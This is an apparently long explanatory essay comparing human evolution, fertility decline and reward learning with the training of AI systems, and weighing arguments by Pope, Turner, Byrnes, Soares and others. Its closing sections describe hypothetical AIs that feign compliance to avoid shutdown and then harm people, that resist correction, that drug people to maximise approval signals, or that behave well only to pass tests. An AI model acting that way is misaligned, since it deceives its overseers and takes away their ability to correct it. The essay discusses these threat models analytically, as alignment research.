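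The genetic variants that affect family size also seem to differ between countries. In a later analysis of 31,396 people in six countries, Tropf and colleagues found a strong interaction between genes and environment. A variant that leads to larger families in one place or decade may have no effect in another, so projecting any of these estimates over several generations is risky.

### Selection in living populations

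Several studies have measured selection more directly. Collins and Page report that among people born in Denmark in 1968 and 1969, those with at least four siblings made up 8.8 per cent of the group but had 15.1 per cent of the children born to it by the end of 1994. The group was only about 26 by then, so some of the excess may come from people who had children early but would not end up with more than the rest.

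Selection may favour early childbearing itself. On Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, women's average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues (2011) attributed part of the change to genes. Most of these women lived before modern contraception, but the case suggests that a trait connected to family size can respond to selection within a few generations.

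In 2023, Iain Mathieson and colleagues searched the DNA of 785,604 people and found 43 regions of the genome associated with having more children or with childlessness. One of these regions affects how the body processes fats, so such associations may have nothing to do with what people want.

A study of Iceland shows that selection may have little effect on what people do. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) found that people with more of the genetic variants associated with long schooling had fewer children, and that a genetic score based on these variants had been falling by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. Over the same period Icelanders spent more and more years in school, so their behaviour changed in the opposite direction to selection, and much faster.

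Aitken (2024), in *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, fears that when nearly everyone has few children, selection against variants that make conception difficult may weaken, and people could become less able to reproduce. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, argue that this takes only a few generations and has already begun. That is a bold claim, since mutations accumulate slowly and couples who stop at two children are seldom near their biological limit.

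### Projecting a recovery

Collins and Page based their projection on the breeder's equation, which farmers' advisers developed to predict how livestock respond to selection. In their version, the change in average fertility over a generation is

Δ*f* = *h*²(*θ* − *f*)

Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, *h*² is heritability, and *θ* is the average size of the families that children grow up in. *θ* is larger than *f* because larger families contribute more children to the average. If one woman has one child and another has three, they average two, but their four children come from families that average (1 + 3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 4 = 2.5. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation would average 2 + 0.3 × (2.5 − 2) = 2.15 children per woman.

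To calculate *θ* for whole countries, Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, as they would if births were distributed randomly among women. In that distribution, *θ* is always *f* + 1, so average fertility rises by 0.3 children every generation, whatever its starting level. If heritability were 0.1, as common variants alone suggest, the rise would be only 0.1.

They put this rise in place of the United Nations' assumption that fertility in countries with small families settles around a long-term average. The results for the end of the century were:

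| Births per woman, 2095–2100 | UN method | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

The world's population is projected to reach 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, and the chance that it will stop growing this century is less than 5 per cent.

Under Collins and Page's model, American fertility should have risen by about 0.1 births per woman between 2015 and 2025, but it fell from about 1.84 to 1.57. The essay *How Long Will Population Fall?* objects that the projection assumes the underlying decline soon stops. Collins and Page acknowledge that they left out new cultural changes that might lower births. They reply that people who had large families despite contraception and careers will make up a growing share of the population, so only a different kind of influence could suppress births again. This is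 a fair point about the long run, but the last decade suggests that new influences arise easily.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) included culture from the start in *Correlations in fertility across generations*. In their model, children inherit a preference for a large or a small family from their parents, but can adopt the lifestyle they prefer only if they see it in at least one of a few randomly chosen role models. At first almost everyone has a large family, although 80 per cent would prefer a small one. When a few people begin to have small families, others see that it is possible and the lifestyle spreads quickly. But those who prefer large families pass that preference on to more children, and over 25 generations fertility climbs back.

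Their second model lets new lifestyles keep appearing and children differ from their parents. Fertility then recovers only partly, according to the Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014). Both models leave out limited resources, governments and mass media. They show which assumptions lead to a recovery, but give no reason to think a real recovery would take 25 generations.

### How fast a high-fertility type spreads

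A short calculation shows how much the outcome depends on whether children take after their parents. Suppose one woman in ten is of a high-fertility type and averages 1.5 daughters, while other women average 0.8. All the other women's daughters have small families too, as do some daughters of the high-fertility type.

| Daughters who keep the high-fertility type | Type's share after 5 generations | Type's share after 10 generations | Population after 10 generations (100 at the start) |
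|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | 98% | 586 |
| 80% | 35% | 53% | 117 |
| 60% | 12% | 13% | 28 |

With generations of 30 years, a high-fertility type that keeps 80 per cent of its daughters needs about 270 years to become a majority. If it keeps 60 per cent, each high-fertility woman leaves only 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 daughters like herself. The type's share still rises slowly, but the whole population shrinks by almost three-quarters.

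Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, derive the general condition for a high-fertility type to grow. Without converts, the share of daughters it keeps, multiplied by the number of daughters per woman, must be greater than 1. Converts help, but may not be enough. In one example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and 80 per cent of those daughters stay high-fertility, while other women have 0.33 daughters each and a quarter of those become high-fertility. Fertility passes strongly from mother to daughter in this example, but the population still shrinks in the long run, by about 1.3 per cent a generation.

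Real families probably pass on their size less faithfully than that. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes a Victorian study of the British upper classes in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' numbers of children ranged from 0.04 to 0.21, depending on the sample. Kolk and colleagues describe such links as growing over time. But in France, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found the link only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born some 35 years earlier.

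The number of daughters can fall as well. Arenberg and colleagues found that the number of children women had by the age of 30 had fallen in all but two of 48 mostly poorer countries. It had also fallen in all 16 groups of Indian women they compared, which were defined by region, religion, schooling, and urban or rural residence. If even the most fertile groups end up below replacement, selection among them will only slow the decline.

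### Low fertility spreads between people

Genes pass only from parents to children, but people also pick up ideas from friends, teachers and strangers. A teacher with no children can influence hundreds of pupils. In Iran, fertility fell from more than six children per woman in the mid-1980s to about two by the mid-2000s. If selection raised fertility by 0.3 children per woman each generation, it would take about 400 years to reverse that fall.

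*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews models of how this happens. In one, people compete for prestigious positions, which take time away from raising children. Those who win are conspicuous, so others copy how they live, including their small families. In another, relatives encourage each other to have children slightly more than friends do, and this encouragement fades as people move away to study or work and see less of their family. If either model is right, people's readiness to learn from others, which presumably helped their ancestors reproduce, now spreads habits that leave them with fewer descendants.

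*Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits* (Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues, 2020) explains why births might fall after deaths do. Suppose a population stays the same size, and people with a low-fertility habit have 20 per cent fewer births than the rest. If 4 per cent of people die each year, births replace only 3.2 per cent of the low-fertility group, so it shrinks by 0.8 per cent. If only 1 per cent die, it shrinks by 0.2 per cent. If people who copy the habit add 0.5 per cent to the group each year, the habit dies out at the higher death rate and spreads at the lower one. In simulations of this process, fertility dropped substantially within one to three generations.

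All of this depends on people with few children having more influence than people with many. Colleran notes that models of cultural evolution typically assume this without explaining why high-status people came to have fewer children. The assumption may be less true now than it was, since richer Swedish men have more children than poorer ones.

The evidence that people affect each other's family size is stronger than the evidence for any one of these mechanisms. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014), in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, studied 22 Polish communities where families had been large. Family size fell as a community's average education rose, and a woman's own education mattered less than her neighbours'. Nakakuni, Tertilt and Yum (2026), in *Low Fertility Around the World*, review studies that found substantial effects of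 this kind among relatives, colleagues and friends. The same influence can also raise births if the people others copy start having more children.

### Groups that keep their children

The Amish, a Christian group in North America that avoids much modern technology, limit this influence by living and schooling their children apart. Amish women commonly have six or more children. Researchers at the Young Center in Pennsylvania estimate that about 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as adults. With three daughters per woman, each generation would be 0.85 × 3 = 2.55 times as large as the one before. Their estimates of the Amish population rose from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024, which is close to that pace.

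If the Amish kept growing at this rate, they would equal the present population of the United States in about seven generations. Long before then, they would outgrow the farmland and isolation that help them keep their children in the community. The Hutterites, who also live apart, have had much smaller families since the middle of the twentieth century.

Most religious groups are far less closed. Arenberg and colleagues found that among American women who attend services, those born in the 1970s had about 20 per cent fewer children than those born in the 1940s, a fall about as large as that among other women. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019, even though religious women have more children.

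The success of the Amish needn't involve any genetic difference in how much people want children. Amish parents can teach their children to have large families, and the parents' alleles spread along with the teaching. In this case, selection acts on a culture that passes mostly from parents to children, as genes do.

### A lag or an escape

If culture settles down, or if some high-fertility group keeps enough of its children as members for long enough, the present gap between desires and fitness will be temporary. Births would recover over centuries, and later generations would descend mainly from people who had many children despite having the means to avoid it. If new ways of living keep arriving faster than genes can respond, the gap could last. Inherited differences that affect family size would still make some alleles more common, but selection would no longer have much influence on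 what people do.

Over the next century, culture will probably affect fertility more than genetic selection does. A recovery in fertility is more plausible over thousands of years, because fertility can stay low only if every group either has few children or fails to keep most of them in the group. A single group that kept having many children and retaining them would eventually raise the average. However, nobody has shown that a group can keep doing this as it grows.

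A recovery would not necessarily make people desire fitness itself. Selection favours only what leads to more children in the conditions of the time, such as a stronger longing for babies, having children earlier or a stricter religion. These would be new proxies, and they too could stop tracking fitness. Collins and Page suggest that virtual reality might one day be attractive enough to change how people spend time with each other. A simulated baby could then satisfy the longing for babies without adding a descendant.

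## Is the right comparison evolution and a person, or a reward system and learned values?

If convincing simulated babies ever exist, some people will first meet one as adults who already know what they want from a child. Others will grow up with them and may learn to want them as easily as children now learn to want puppies. The standard comparison between evolution and machine learning doesn't separate these groups because it skips childhood, going straight from natural selection to an adult with desires.

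The computer scientist Quintin Pope objected to this omission in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022). He points out that selection acted on genomes, not directly on what people value. Genomes set up the brain's learning rules and its reward circuitry, which responds to events such as a sweet taste with a signal that strengthens whatever behaviour led to them. Learning then produces a person's values. Pope says that a person's reward circuitry, learning rules and surroundings "screen off" evolution, meaning that someone who knew all three would learn nothing more about that person's values from knowing how the circuitry evolved.

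On this account there are two comparisons to choose from:

| | Evolution and a person | Reward system and learned values |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | Natural selection | Learning during a lifetime |
| Base objective | Inclusive fitness | Reward |
| Mesa-objective | What people want | What a person has learned to value |
| Past conditions | The ancestral environment | The person's life so far |

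Learning within a lifetime is much faster than natural selection. In a later essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in twenty years. Selection changes the mixture of genomes only once in that time.

### Growing up with ice cream

A simple learning rule shows how the levels fit together. Suppose that a child's brain stores a value *V* for each food and changes it after every serving:

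new *V* = *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is the reward from the taste and *α* is the speed of learning, and the genome supplies both. The difference *r* − *V* is how much better the food was than expected. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found in the 1990s that dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to roughly this difference. If *r* is 1 and *α* is 0.2, a child values ice cream at 0 before first tasting it, at 0.67 after five servings and at 0.89 after ten. A child of Pleistocene foragers with the same genome would learn to value honey in this way but would never come to want ice cream, because there was none to taste.

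The agent in the maze had finished training before it met a blue door, but a modern child learns what she wants in a world that already has ice cream. Pope therefore describes ancestral and modern people as two separate training runs of the same design, rather than as one trained system in two environments. When the child eats ice cream, her brain rewards her for it and she comes to want more, as anyone who knew what her brain rewards could have predicted.

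An adult forager who had never seen ice cream would be more like the agent in the new maze. He might ignore it because he had never learned to value it. But after one spoonful his brain would begin to adjust as hers did, so even he isn't like a model that has finished training.

This is a good objection to using ice cream as an example of a learned goal that fails in new conditions, but the gap between sweetness and fitness remains. Newborns already like sweetness, so *r* comes from the genome, and it stays high even where more sugar does harm. In machine-learning terms, the girl learned exactly what she was rewarded for, and the fault is in the reward.

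Pope's objection is weaker for contraception. When health workers brought contraceptives to women's homes in Matlab, births fell within a few years, although most of the women had formed their wishes about sex and family life without easy access to contraception. The visits may have changed what some of them wanted, but many probably got contraceptives after most of the relevant learning had happened. People who grew up with the pill differ because they could also learn early to expect a small family.

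### The genome as code

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who applies neuroscience to AI safety, prefers to compare the genome to the code that programmers write for a learning system. In Byrnes (2025), *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, the system is a program that learns to play Pac-Man. Learning during a lifetime corresponds to its training, and an adult corresponds to the trained player. Evolution corresponds at most to an automatic search for a few good settings. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas and its good behaviour does not.)

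Byrnes imagines a demigod called Ev who designed human beings 100,000 years ago and wanted each of them to have high inclusive fitness. Ev gave them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, including an aversion to injury and a liking for sugar that depends on hunger. She tested the design in Africa as it was then, where it worked well, and left it to run. When she returns in 2025, she finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. She had given them curiosity so that they would explore their surroundings, but they explore imaginary landscapes in video games without leaving the house.

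Some people take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite they evolved to have. This is a problem for Kaj Sotala's view that people are still pursuing what selection favoured. They still get hungry, but some of them have learned to value being thin or healthy, and that value leads them to weaken an innate drive. Separating reward from learned values is useful here because the standard comparison between evolution and a person would put both under "what people want".

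Byrnes accepts much of Pope's criticism but still finds a gap. Ev had chosen every drive and tested the result, but she couldn't foresee what people would value once they had changed their own surroundings. The story gives evolution expectations, which natural selection doesn't have, and Byrnes admits that one can assign Ev any goal that would have led to the same design. Selection also continued during the 100,000 years that Ev was away. In several populations that kept dairy animals, for instance, it spread the ability to digest milk in adulthood within the last ten thousand years.

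### Can a genome reward status?

The alternative comparison also limits which desires could be innate. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) starts from a problem AI developers would face if they wanted a system to value trees. The system will probably learn a concept of a tree, but nobody knows before training where in the network that concept will be, so nobody can write code in advance that detects and rewards it.

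According to Turner, the genome is in much the same position with concepts that a brain learns, such as death or another person's higher status. It can specify a circuit that responds to signals from the eye or tongue, because those signals arrive at predictable places. It could therefore specify a detector for cute faces, but probably not one for the thought "she outranks me". People born blind are evidence against the idea that the genome could locate a concept by its distance from the visual areas, because those areas develop very differently in them, yet they care about others as much as anyone does.

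If Turner is right, sweetness and perhaps the sight of a baby can be rewarding from birth, while the desire for status has to develop from simpler rewards, such as smiles, attention and food. The correlation between status and number of children could not rule out this rival explanation for the desire for status.

A commenter on the essay objects that older parts of the brain controlled fear and other bodily states long before the cortex evolved. The cortex, which holds most learned concepts, learns partly by predicting those states, so its concepts are connected to them from the start. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can set off bodily fear. Turner asks how anyone knows that the genome reaches abstract concepts in this way. He put the chance that it reaches several interesting ones at 4 per cent, then 8, then 3. Those estimates are low, given that neither side offers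 a decisive experiment and that a fear response to an imagined attacker does show that learned thoughts and old circuits are connected somehow.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller also argued against the view in *The heritability of human values* (2022), citing evidence that differences in people's values are partly heritable. Twin studies have found this for the number of children people want. But a value can be heritable even if no gene refers to it. Suppose two girls differ in one gene, which makes babies' faces more rewarding to one of them. She spends more time with babies, enjoys it more, and at twenty wants three children when the other wants one. The difference is genetic, yet both had to learn what a child is and to want one. A commenter on Miller's essay guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything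 an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

### Why most people don't seek reward itself

If reward is the base objective, people could satisfy it best by stimulating their reward circuits directly, which writers on AI call wireheading. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their brains. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy reported that some rats, given only a short time each day to choose between this current and food, chose the current and starved.

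Most people seem to want other things more than reward. Pope imagines a button that would give someone the greatest possible reward but also kill a member of their family. He expects most people would not press it, because they would still act on values they learned before the button appeared. In the comparison between the reward system and learned values, this is pseudo-alignment, because the values matched the reward until the button appeared.

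*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), also by Turner, explains how this could happen. Someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the taste triggers a reward. The brain then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person comes to care about pizza and friends. Someone who had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry" would become a little more interested in reward itself. Once people care about other things, they can see that wireheading would stop them from pursuing those things, so they have a reason to avoid it.

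Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without pizza over pizza without reward. In a footnote, he grants that most people would prefer the pleasure without the pizza unless they were very hungry. He notes that pleasure may not be the same as the brain's reward signal, but the concession still suggests that people care about reward, or something close to it, more than his title implies. According to an answer to the question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a simple learning algorithm that only strengthens successful behaviour can produce an inner planner that models its surroundings and aims at reward, because such planning earns more reward.

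In academic slides from 2026, De Font Reaulx offers a third account, in which reward is evidence of how valuable something is. Suppose a person wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and then wants it less. Reasoning has changed the value directly, without another taste, which the simple rule for ice cream doesn't allow.

The evidence from people who have had access to direct stimulation is less reassuring than the imaginary button. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her brain to control pain. It also gave her erotic sensations, and at times she used it all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. This is a single case, but there is more data on drugs. James Anthony and colleagues estimated in 1994 that about 17 per cent of Americans who had tried cocaine had become dependent on it. Most had not, but the people most likely to become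 dependent may be among those most willing to try it, and law, cost and fear limit how much the rest take. In an experiment by Magalie Lenoir and colleagues (2007), 94 per cent of rats made to choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin preferred the water, so a drug that acts on the reward system doesn't automatically displace everything else.

People may also refuse partly because they dislike change. Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine learning that their whole life had been a simulation, and nearly half chose to stay in it. People who value only real friends and real pizza should have wanted to leave.

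Pope takes people's usual refusal to wirehead as good news. A person who grew up loving dogs would probably not wipe them out after becoming very powerful, so learned values can survive a large increase in ability. One can equally see the refusal as a second gap, between values and reward, on top of the gap between reward and fitness. The second gap may partly offset the first gap's harm to fitness, though. A mother who cared only about reward would press the button and let her child starve, while one who refuses goes on feeding the child. Refusing therefore helps pass on her genes, although selection can hardly have favoured it for that reason, since our ancestors had few ways to wirehead.

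Byrnes says he doesn't want to take cocaine, but he thinks cultures with enough time and technology tend to drift towards things that trigger innate drives more strongly and directly, such as ice cream, video games and fentanyl. No individual has to want reward for this to happen, because companies can find out what people come back to and sell more of it. Byrnes thinks people's strongest values come from social drives, which technology has so far been bad at satisfying without other people. He thinks artificial friends could change this.

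### In defence of the standard comparison

Someone who prefers the standard comparison can accept everything Pope says about childhood and add it to the formula. Let *g* be a genome, *e* an environment, and *L*(*g*, *e*) the person who results when someone with that genome grows up there. Selection then favours, roughly,

chosen *g* = argmax<sub>*g*</sub> E(fitness of *L*(*g*, *e*))

with *e* as the ancestral environment. This is the first step of Hubinger and colleagues' account, with learning included in the behaviour that a design produces. In a modern environment *e*′ the same genome yields a different person, *L*(*g*, *e*′), and nothing in the formula ensures that this person's fitness is high. Pope is right that no modern person trained in the ancestral environment, but the genome did. A defender can treat the genome as the trained system and growing up as part of what it does once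 it is in use.

Like the original, this formula has no term for what the person values. If a genome that produces people who love their children and one that produces people who love being needed lead to the same number of descendants in *e*, selection favors neither. Learning has the same problem. A girl whose father always gives her ice cream in the kitchen could learn to want ice cream, cold sweet things, or time with her father, and each would have led to the same rewards. Turner makes this point himself, with an example much like the red doors in the maze. He cites evolution and inclusive fitness to show that selecting for something need not produce a system that aims at it, so he too relies on the standard comparison as an existence proof.

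The two comparisons differ more over how large a gap to expect. Selection could change only a fairly simple reward system and then had no influence on a person for the next several decades. Both facts are specific to evolution and could explain why people ended up so far from wanting fitness. Pope argues in a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* that two situations can look alike but have such different causes that we can't infer anything about one from the other. This is too strong an objection to the claim that such gaps are possible, since one example is enough to support that claim, but it is a fair warning against estimating the size of one gap from another.

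Pope adds that researchers can observe billions of people learning now, whereas human evolution happened once and mostly can't be observed. But those people aren't independent cases, because they have very similar reward systems that all come from the same evolutionary history.

### Genes and cleverer brains

Miller also argues from the relation between genes and brains that a simple process can keep a much cleverer one broadly aligned with it. Genes can't see, plan or react to events, and selection changes them only over generations. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion. Yet animals across this range mostly eat what nourishes them, avoid predators and mate with their own species, and those that care for young usually do so well enough. On Miller's account, this came about over some 540 million years because reward systems varied and selection favoured the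 ones that taught animals useful things.

He illustrates it with a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman. Their artificial creatures lived among plants and carnivores, and each had two small networks. One chose actions and could learn. The other judged whether a situation was good or bad, and was fixed by the creature's genes. Nothing in the simulated world labelled anything as a reward. A creature that inherited bad judgements got better at approaching carnivores, and died. Populations that both evolved and learned did better than populations that did only one. The simulation is a working example of the two-level account, and it shows that selection can produce good judgements without controlling the actions a creature learns from them.

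Miller himself is cautious, because the animals alive today are the survivors and he counts the failures in the quadrillions. That count probably exaggerates how hard it is to evolve a brain that rewards the right things. Most animals that die young die of hunger, disease or predators, not because their brains rewarded the wrong thing, and evolution needs vast numbers of trials to solve even easy problems.

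This argument is limited because selection kept correcting these reward systems while their surroundings changed slowly. Many East Asian people carry gene variants that make alcohol unpleasant, and these may have spread because drinking did harm, although biologists also have other explanations. If selection did favour them for that reason, it took thousands of years to weaken the attraction of one drug. Cannell's argument that human intelligence has served evolution well is limited in the same way, because people have been able to remake their surroundings so thoroughly for only a very short time.

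### Values learned from other people

Some values fit neither comparison well, because people learn them from what others say and do. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that human values are mainly concepts people acquire through language, which are linked to innate rewards only through a web of associations. The essay warns that it is far ahead of the science and almost certainly wrong in places. But a wish for exactly two children, or for a son to carry on the family name, looks more like a learned idea than a response to something people can taste or see.

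Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli (2009) found that women born and raised in the United States had more children if their parents came from countries with high fertility. Genes might explain part of this, but families probably also pass on wishes about family size by teaching and example. In that case, a woman who stops at two children may be following what she learned about normal family size, rather than a faulty proxy for fitness or a faulty lesson from reward.

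What one can conclude about desires therefore depends on which process one takes to be doing the training:

| Claim | If selection trains the person | If reward trains the person |
|---|---|---|
| People don't pursue fitness for its own sake | True, and a gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective | True, but no surprise, since nobody's brain rewards fitness as such |
| The taste for sugar is a proxy for fitness | True | True of the reward; a love of ice cream is a correct lesson from it |
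| Modern desires are ancestral goals in new surroundings | Roughly true | False, since modern people learned their goals in modern surroundings |
| Contraception serves an old desire more capably | True for many couples | True of adults who met it late; those who grew up with it may have learned different wishes |
| Most people would refuse direct reward | Not a failure, since refusing usually serves fitness | A gap between learned values and reward |

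## What does the human case show about trained AI systems?

People ended up with goals other than the one their training process selected for, whether that process is taken to be natural selection or reward. Writers on AI draw several conclusions from this. The most modest is that a process that judges systems only by their results can produce a system with a different goal, and a single good example is enough to establish that. Other writers treat human history as evidence of how often such a gap appears and how wide it becomes, or as a model of how AI systems will come to misbehave. These conclusions need more than one example.

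### What one example can prove

In the discussion under *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala separates a weak version of the argument from evolution from a strong one. In the weak version, selection favoured certain behaviours because they raised fitness, and people continue them even where they no longer raise it. Similarly, an AI trained to do something in one context may not do what its makers intended in a different context. In the strong version, what people do now has nothing to do with what selection favoured, so a trained AI will probably stray from its intended goal until its behaviour is unrecognizable. Sotala accepts the weak version and rejects the strong one. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also accepts that a selected system can have other goals, but holds that evolution can't show much more.

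One commenter tells Sotala that the weak version is enough for the argument. An AI might want to make tiny metal squiggles, and please people only because they would otherwise switch it off. Once they can't switch it off, the same desire leads it to make squiggles in ways that harm them. It doesn't need a new drive, just as people didn't need a new desire to start using contraception. The example explains how the weak version could end in disaster, but gives no reason to think that an AI would want squiggles.

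Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that the fact that people care about more than spreading their genes gives us any further reason to worry about AI. The example of the red doors in the maze already illustrates the general point. An AI that learns to answer truthfully where people know the answer might be truthful everywhere, or it might lie whenever nobody can check. Someone who accepts this learns little from one more example. Garfinkel even thinks it would be more worrying if people cared only about spreading their genes.

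He finds the human record on violence mildly reassuring. High estimates imply about one killing for every four of our ancestors, so killing must sometimes have helped them reproduce. Yet most people now find it very hard to kill and will give up a lot to avoid it. The aversion is weaker for methods our ancestors didn't have, such as drone strikes, and a small minority of people hardly feel it. He gives the human case a B-minus as a model for training AI systems not to murder.

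The reply he received largely agrees that the human case adds little for someone who already accepts the general argument. It is still a useful counterexample for anyone who assumes that training always finds the simplest goal and that the simplest goal is the intended one.

### The sharp left turn

Soares draws a stronger conclusion from the comparison in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects some AI system to become good at fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system will no longer behave well after it.

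His model is the change from apes to people. Apes couldn't reason about fitness. When their descendants became able to, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of fitness. The alignment with selection that an observer might have seen in the apes lasted only as long as they couldn't reason about fitness.

According to Soares, inaccurate thinking causes failure in many different tasks, so a system that learns to think more accurately in some tasks is likely to improve at others. Nothing similar pulls its goals towards the ones its makers prefer. People fit this pattern, he argues, since clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their love of good meals with calculations of fitness. As a system becomes more capable, it also gains reasons to resist the restraints its makers trained into it, such as letting them switch it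 off.

The human case supports one part of this argument well. People learned what selection favours without coming to want it, so understanding a training criterion doesn't by itself make anyone adopt it. The human case supports the prediction of a sudden leap less well. Pope argues that human abilities leapt for a reason specific to evolution. In most species, nearly everything a generation learns is lost when it dies. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, it accumulated far faster than genes could change. AI developers don't discard what a network has learned after every step of training, so he sees no comparable gain for an AI from starting to keep what was previously lost.

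Soares knew of the reply that culture explains the human leap in ability, but chose not to argue the point in his essay. Pope's objection is a good reason not to expect a leap merely because humans made one. It doesn't address the other half of the prediction, that goals will fail to carry over, because that could also happen when abilities grow slowly.

### Ice cream and predictability

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts more weight on how hard trained preferences are to predict. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases its core argument as the claim that even if you know what process produced a mind, you can predict little about what it will want outside the conditions of that process. For example, someone who knew only that selection favoured eating energy-rich food could not easily have predicted ice cream, let alone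 sucralose.

The book warns that AI developers can reward only outward behaviour. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a system trained on people's approval might learn to produce signs of happiness, then find that drugging people produces more of them. It might also develop a stranger preference, as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. The book concludes that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

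That conclusion is much stronger than the example supports. Ice cream would have been hard to predict in detail, but someone who knew that people liked sugar, fat and cold drinks on hot days could have guessed that they would like something similar. Going from "hard to predict" to "almost certainly bad" also requires assuming that only a tiny share of an AI's possible preferences would be good for people. The book argues for this assumption, but the ice cream example doesn't support it.

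### How often and how badly

The human case is also a sample of one. Suppose someone doesn't know what share of selection processes end with a gap between criterion and goal, and treats every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After seeing one process end with such a gap, they should expect a share of 67 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 16 to 99 per cent. This estimate applies to AI training only if it belongs to the same group of processes as evolution, which is the point in dispute.

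The size of the gap between human desires and fitness depends on how it is measured. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the claim that people are aligned with selection because so many want children. They point out that people don't compete to donate sperm and that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. One of Sotala's critics adds that if AI systems were as well aligned with human values as people are with fitness, human values wouldn't do very well. Sotala answers that human motives have stayed recognizable. An ancient warrior might find modern office life contemptible, but modern readers can understand what motivates Homer's heroes.

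dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, suggests dividing the question. Evolution broke fitness down into simpler goals, such as not being hungry, and then produced people who pursue those goals. It may have done the second part much better than the first. A woman who buys a grapefruit because she is hungry is doing just what her hunger is for, however little the purchase adds to her descendants. If so, the human case is a warning about choosing poor stand-ins more than about training a system to pursue the ones chosen. dynomight admits that the division may not make sense, since nothing in selection ever chose a sub-goal and then trained for it.

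Another commenter on Sotala's essay thinks a moderate gap may not matter. If an AI moves the world a distance *d* in a direction at an angle *θ* to the one people want, they gain

*d* × cos *θ*

With *θ* at 30 degrees, a system that moves the world 10 units gives people 8.7 units of what they want, and a system ten times as powerful gives them 87. This calculation omits the sideways movement, *d* × sin *θ*, which grows from 5 units to 50. If people could tolerate 20 units of sideways movement before losing something essential, the weaker system would succeed but the stronger one would be catastrophic. Whether an imperfect goal is good enough therefore depends on how powerful the system is.

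### Differences between selection and AI training

A commenter on Soares's essay says that any method that succeeds in aligning AI will rely on some difference between AI training and evolution. So without an account of those differences, the human case can't show which methods will fail.

| Natural selection | AI training | Which way it cuts |
|---|---|---|
| No foresight | Designers can test, inspect, retrain and choose the data | Towards safety, as far as tests reveal the faults |
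| Ancestors had no concept of fitness | Models learn about human values from text | Towards safety if training attaches a goal to that knowledge, which it may not |
| Acts on a small genome | Adjusts every number in the network | Disputed |
| Favoured many separate motives | Can reward one thing throughout | Towards safety in principle, but developers now reward many things |
| Shaped social animals with similar brains | Shapes a system unlike the people it deals with | Against expecting human kindness |

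The designers' foresight is the most important difference, and Soares concedes that it gives people a better chance than natural selection had. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that for this reason animal breeding would be a better comparison. If careful people had bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he would expect those traits to hold across the present range of human behaviour and to fail only at abilities far beyond it. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar proposal.

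A Russian breeding project is good evidence that selection can produce the disposition it aims at. From 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut bred silver foxes for tameness alone. Trut reported in 1999 that 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation were eager for human contact, and that the share had since risen to 70 to 80 per cent. But a capable AI, unlike a fox, might understand the test used to select it and behave well in order to pass.

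The second difference in the table is Pope's main ground for optimism. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he points out that AI models encounter human values throughout their training, whereas our ancestors had no concept of fitness. The book's supplement replies, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that a system probably won't adopt a preference just because its training data mention it. Similarly, people who learn about fitness in biology don't usually start to value it. But nothing rewards them for doing so, while developers can reward a model for acting on the values it has read about. This gives developers a real advantage, though a model rewarded for acting on those values may still do so from other motives.

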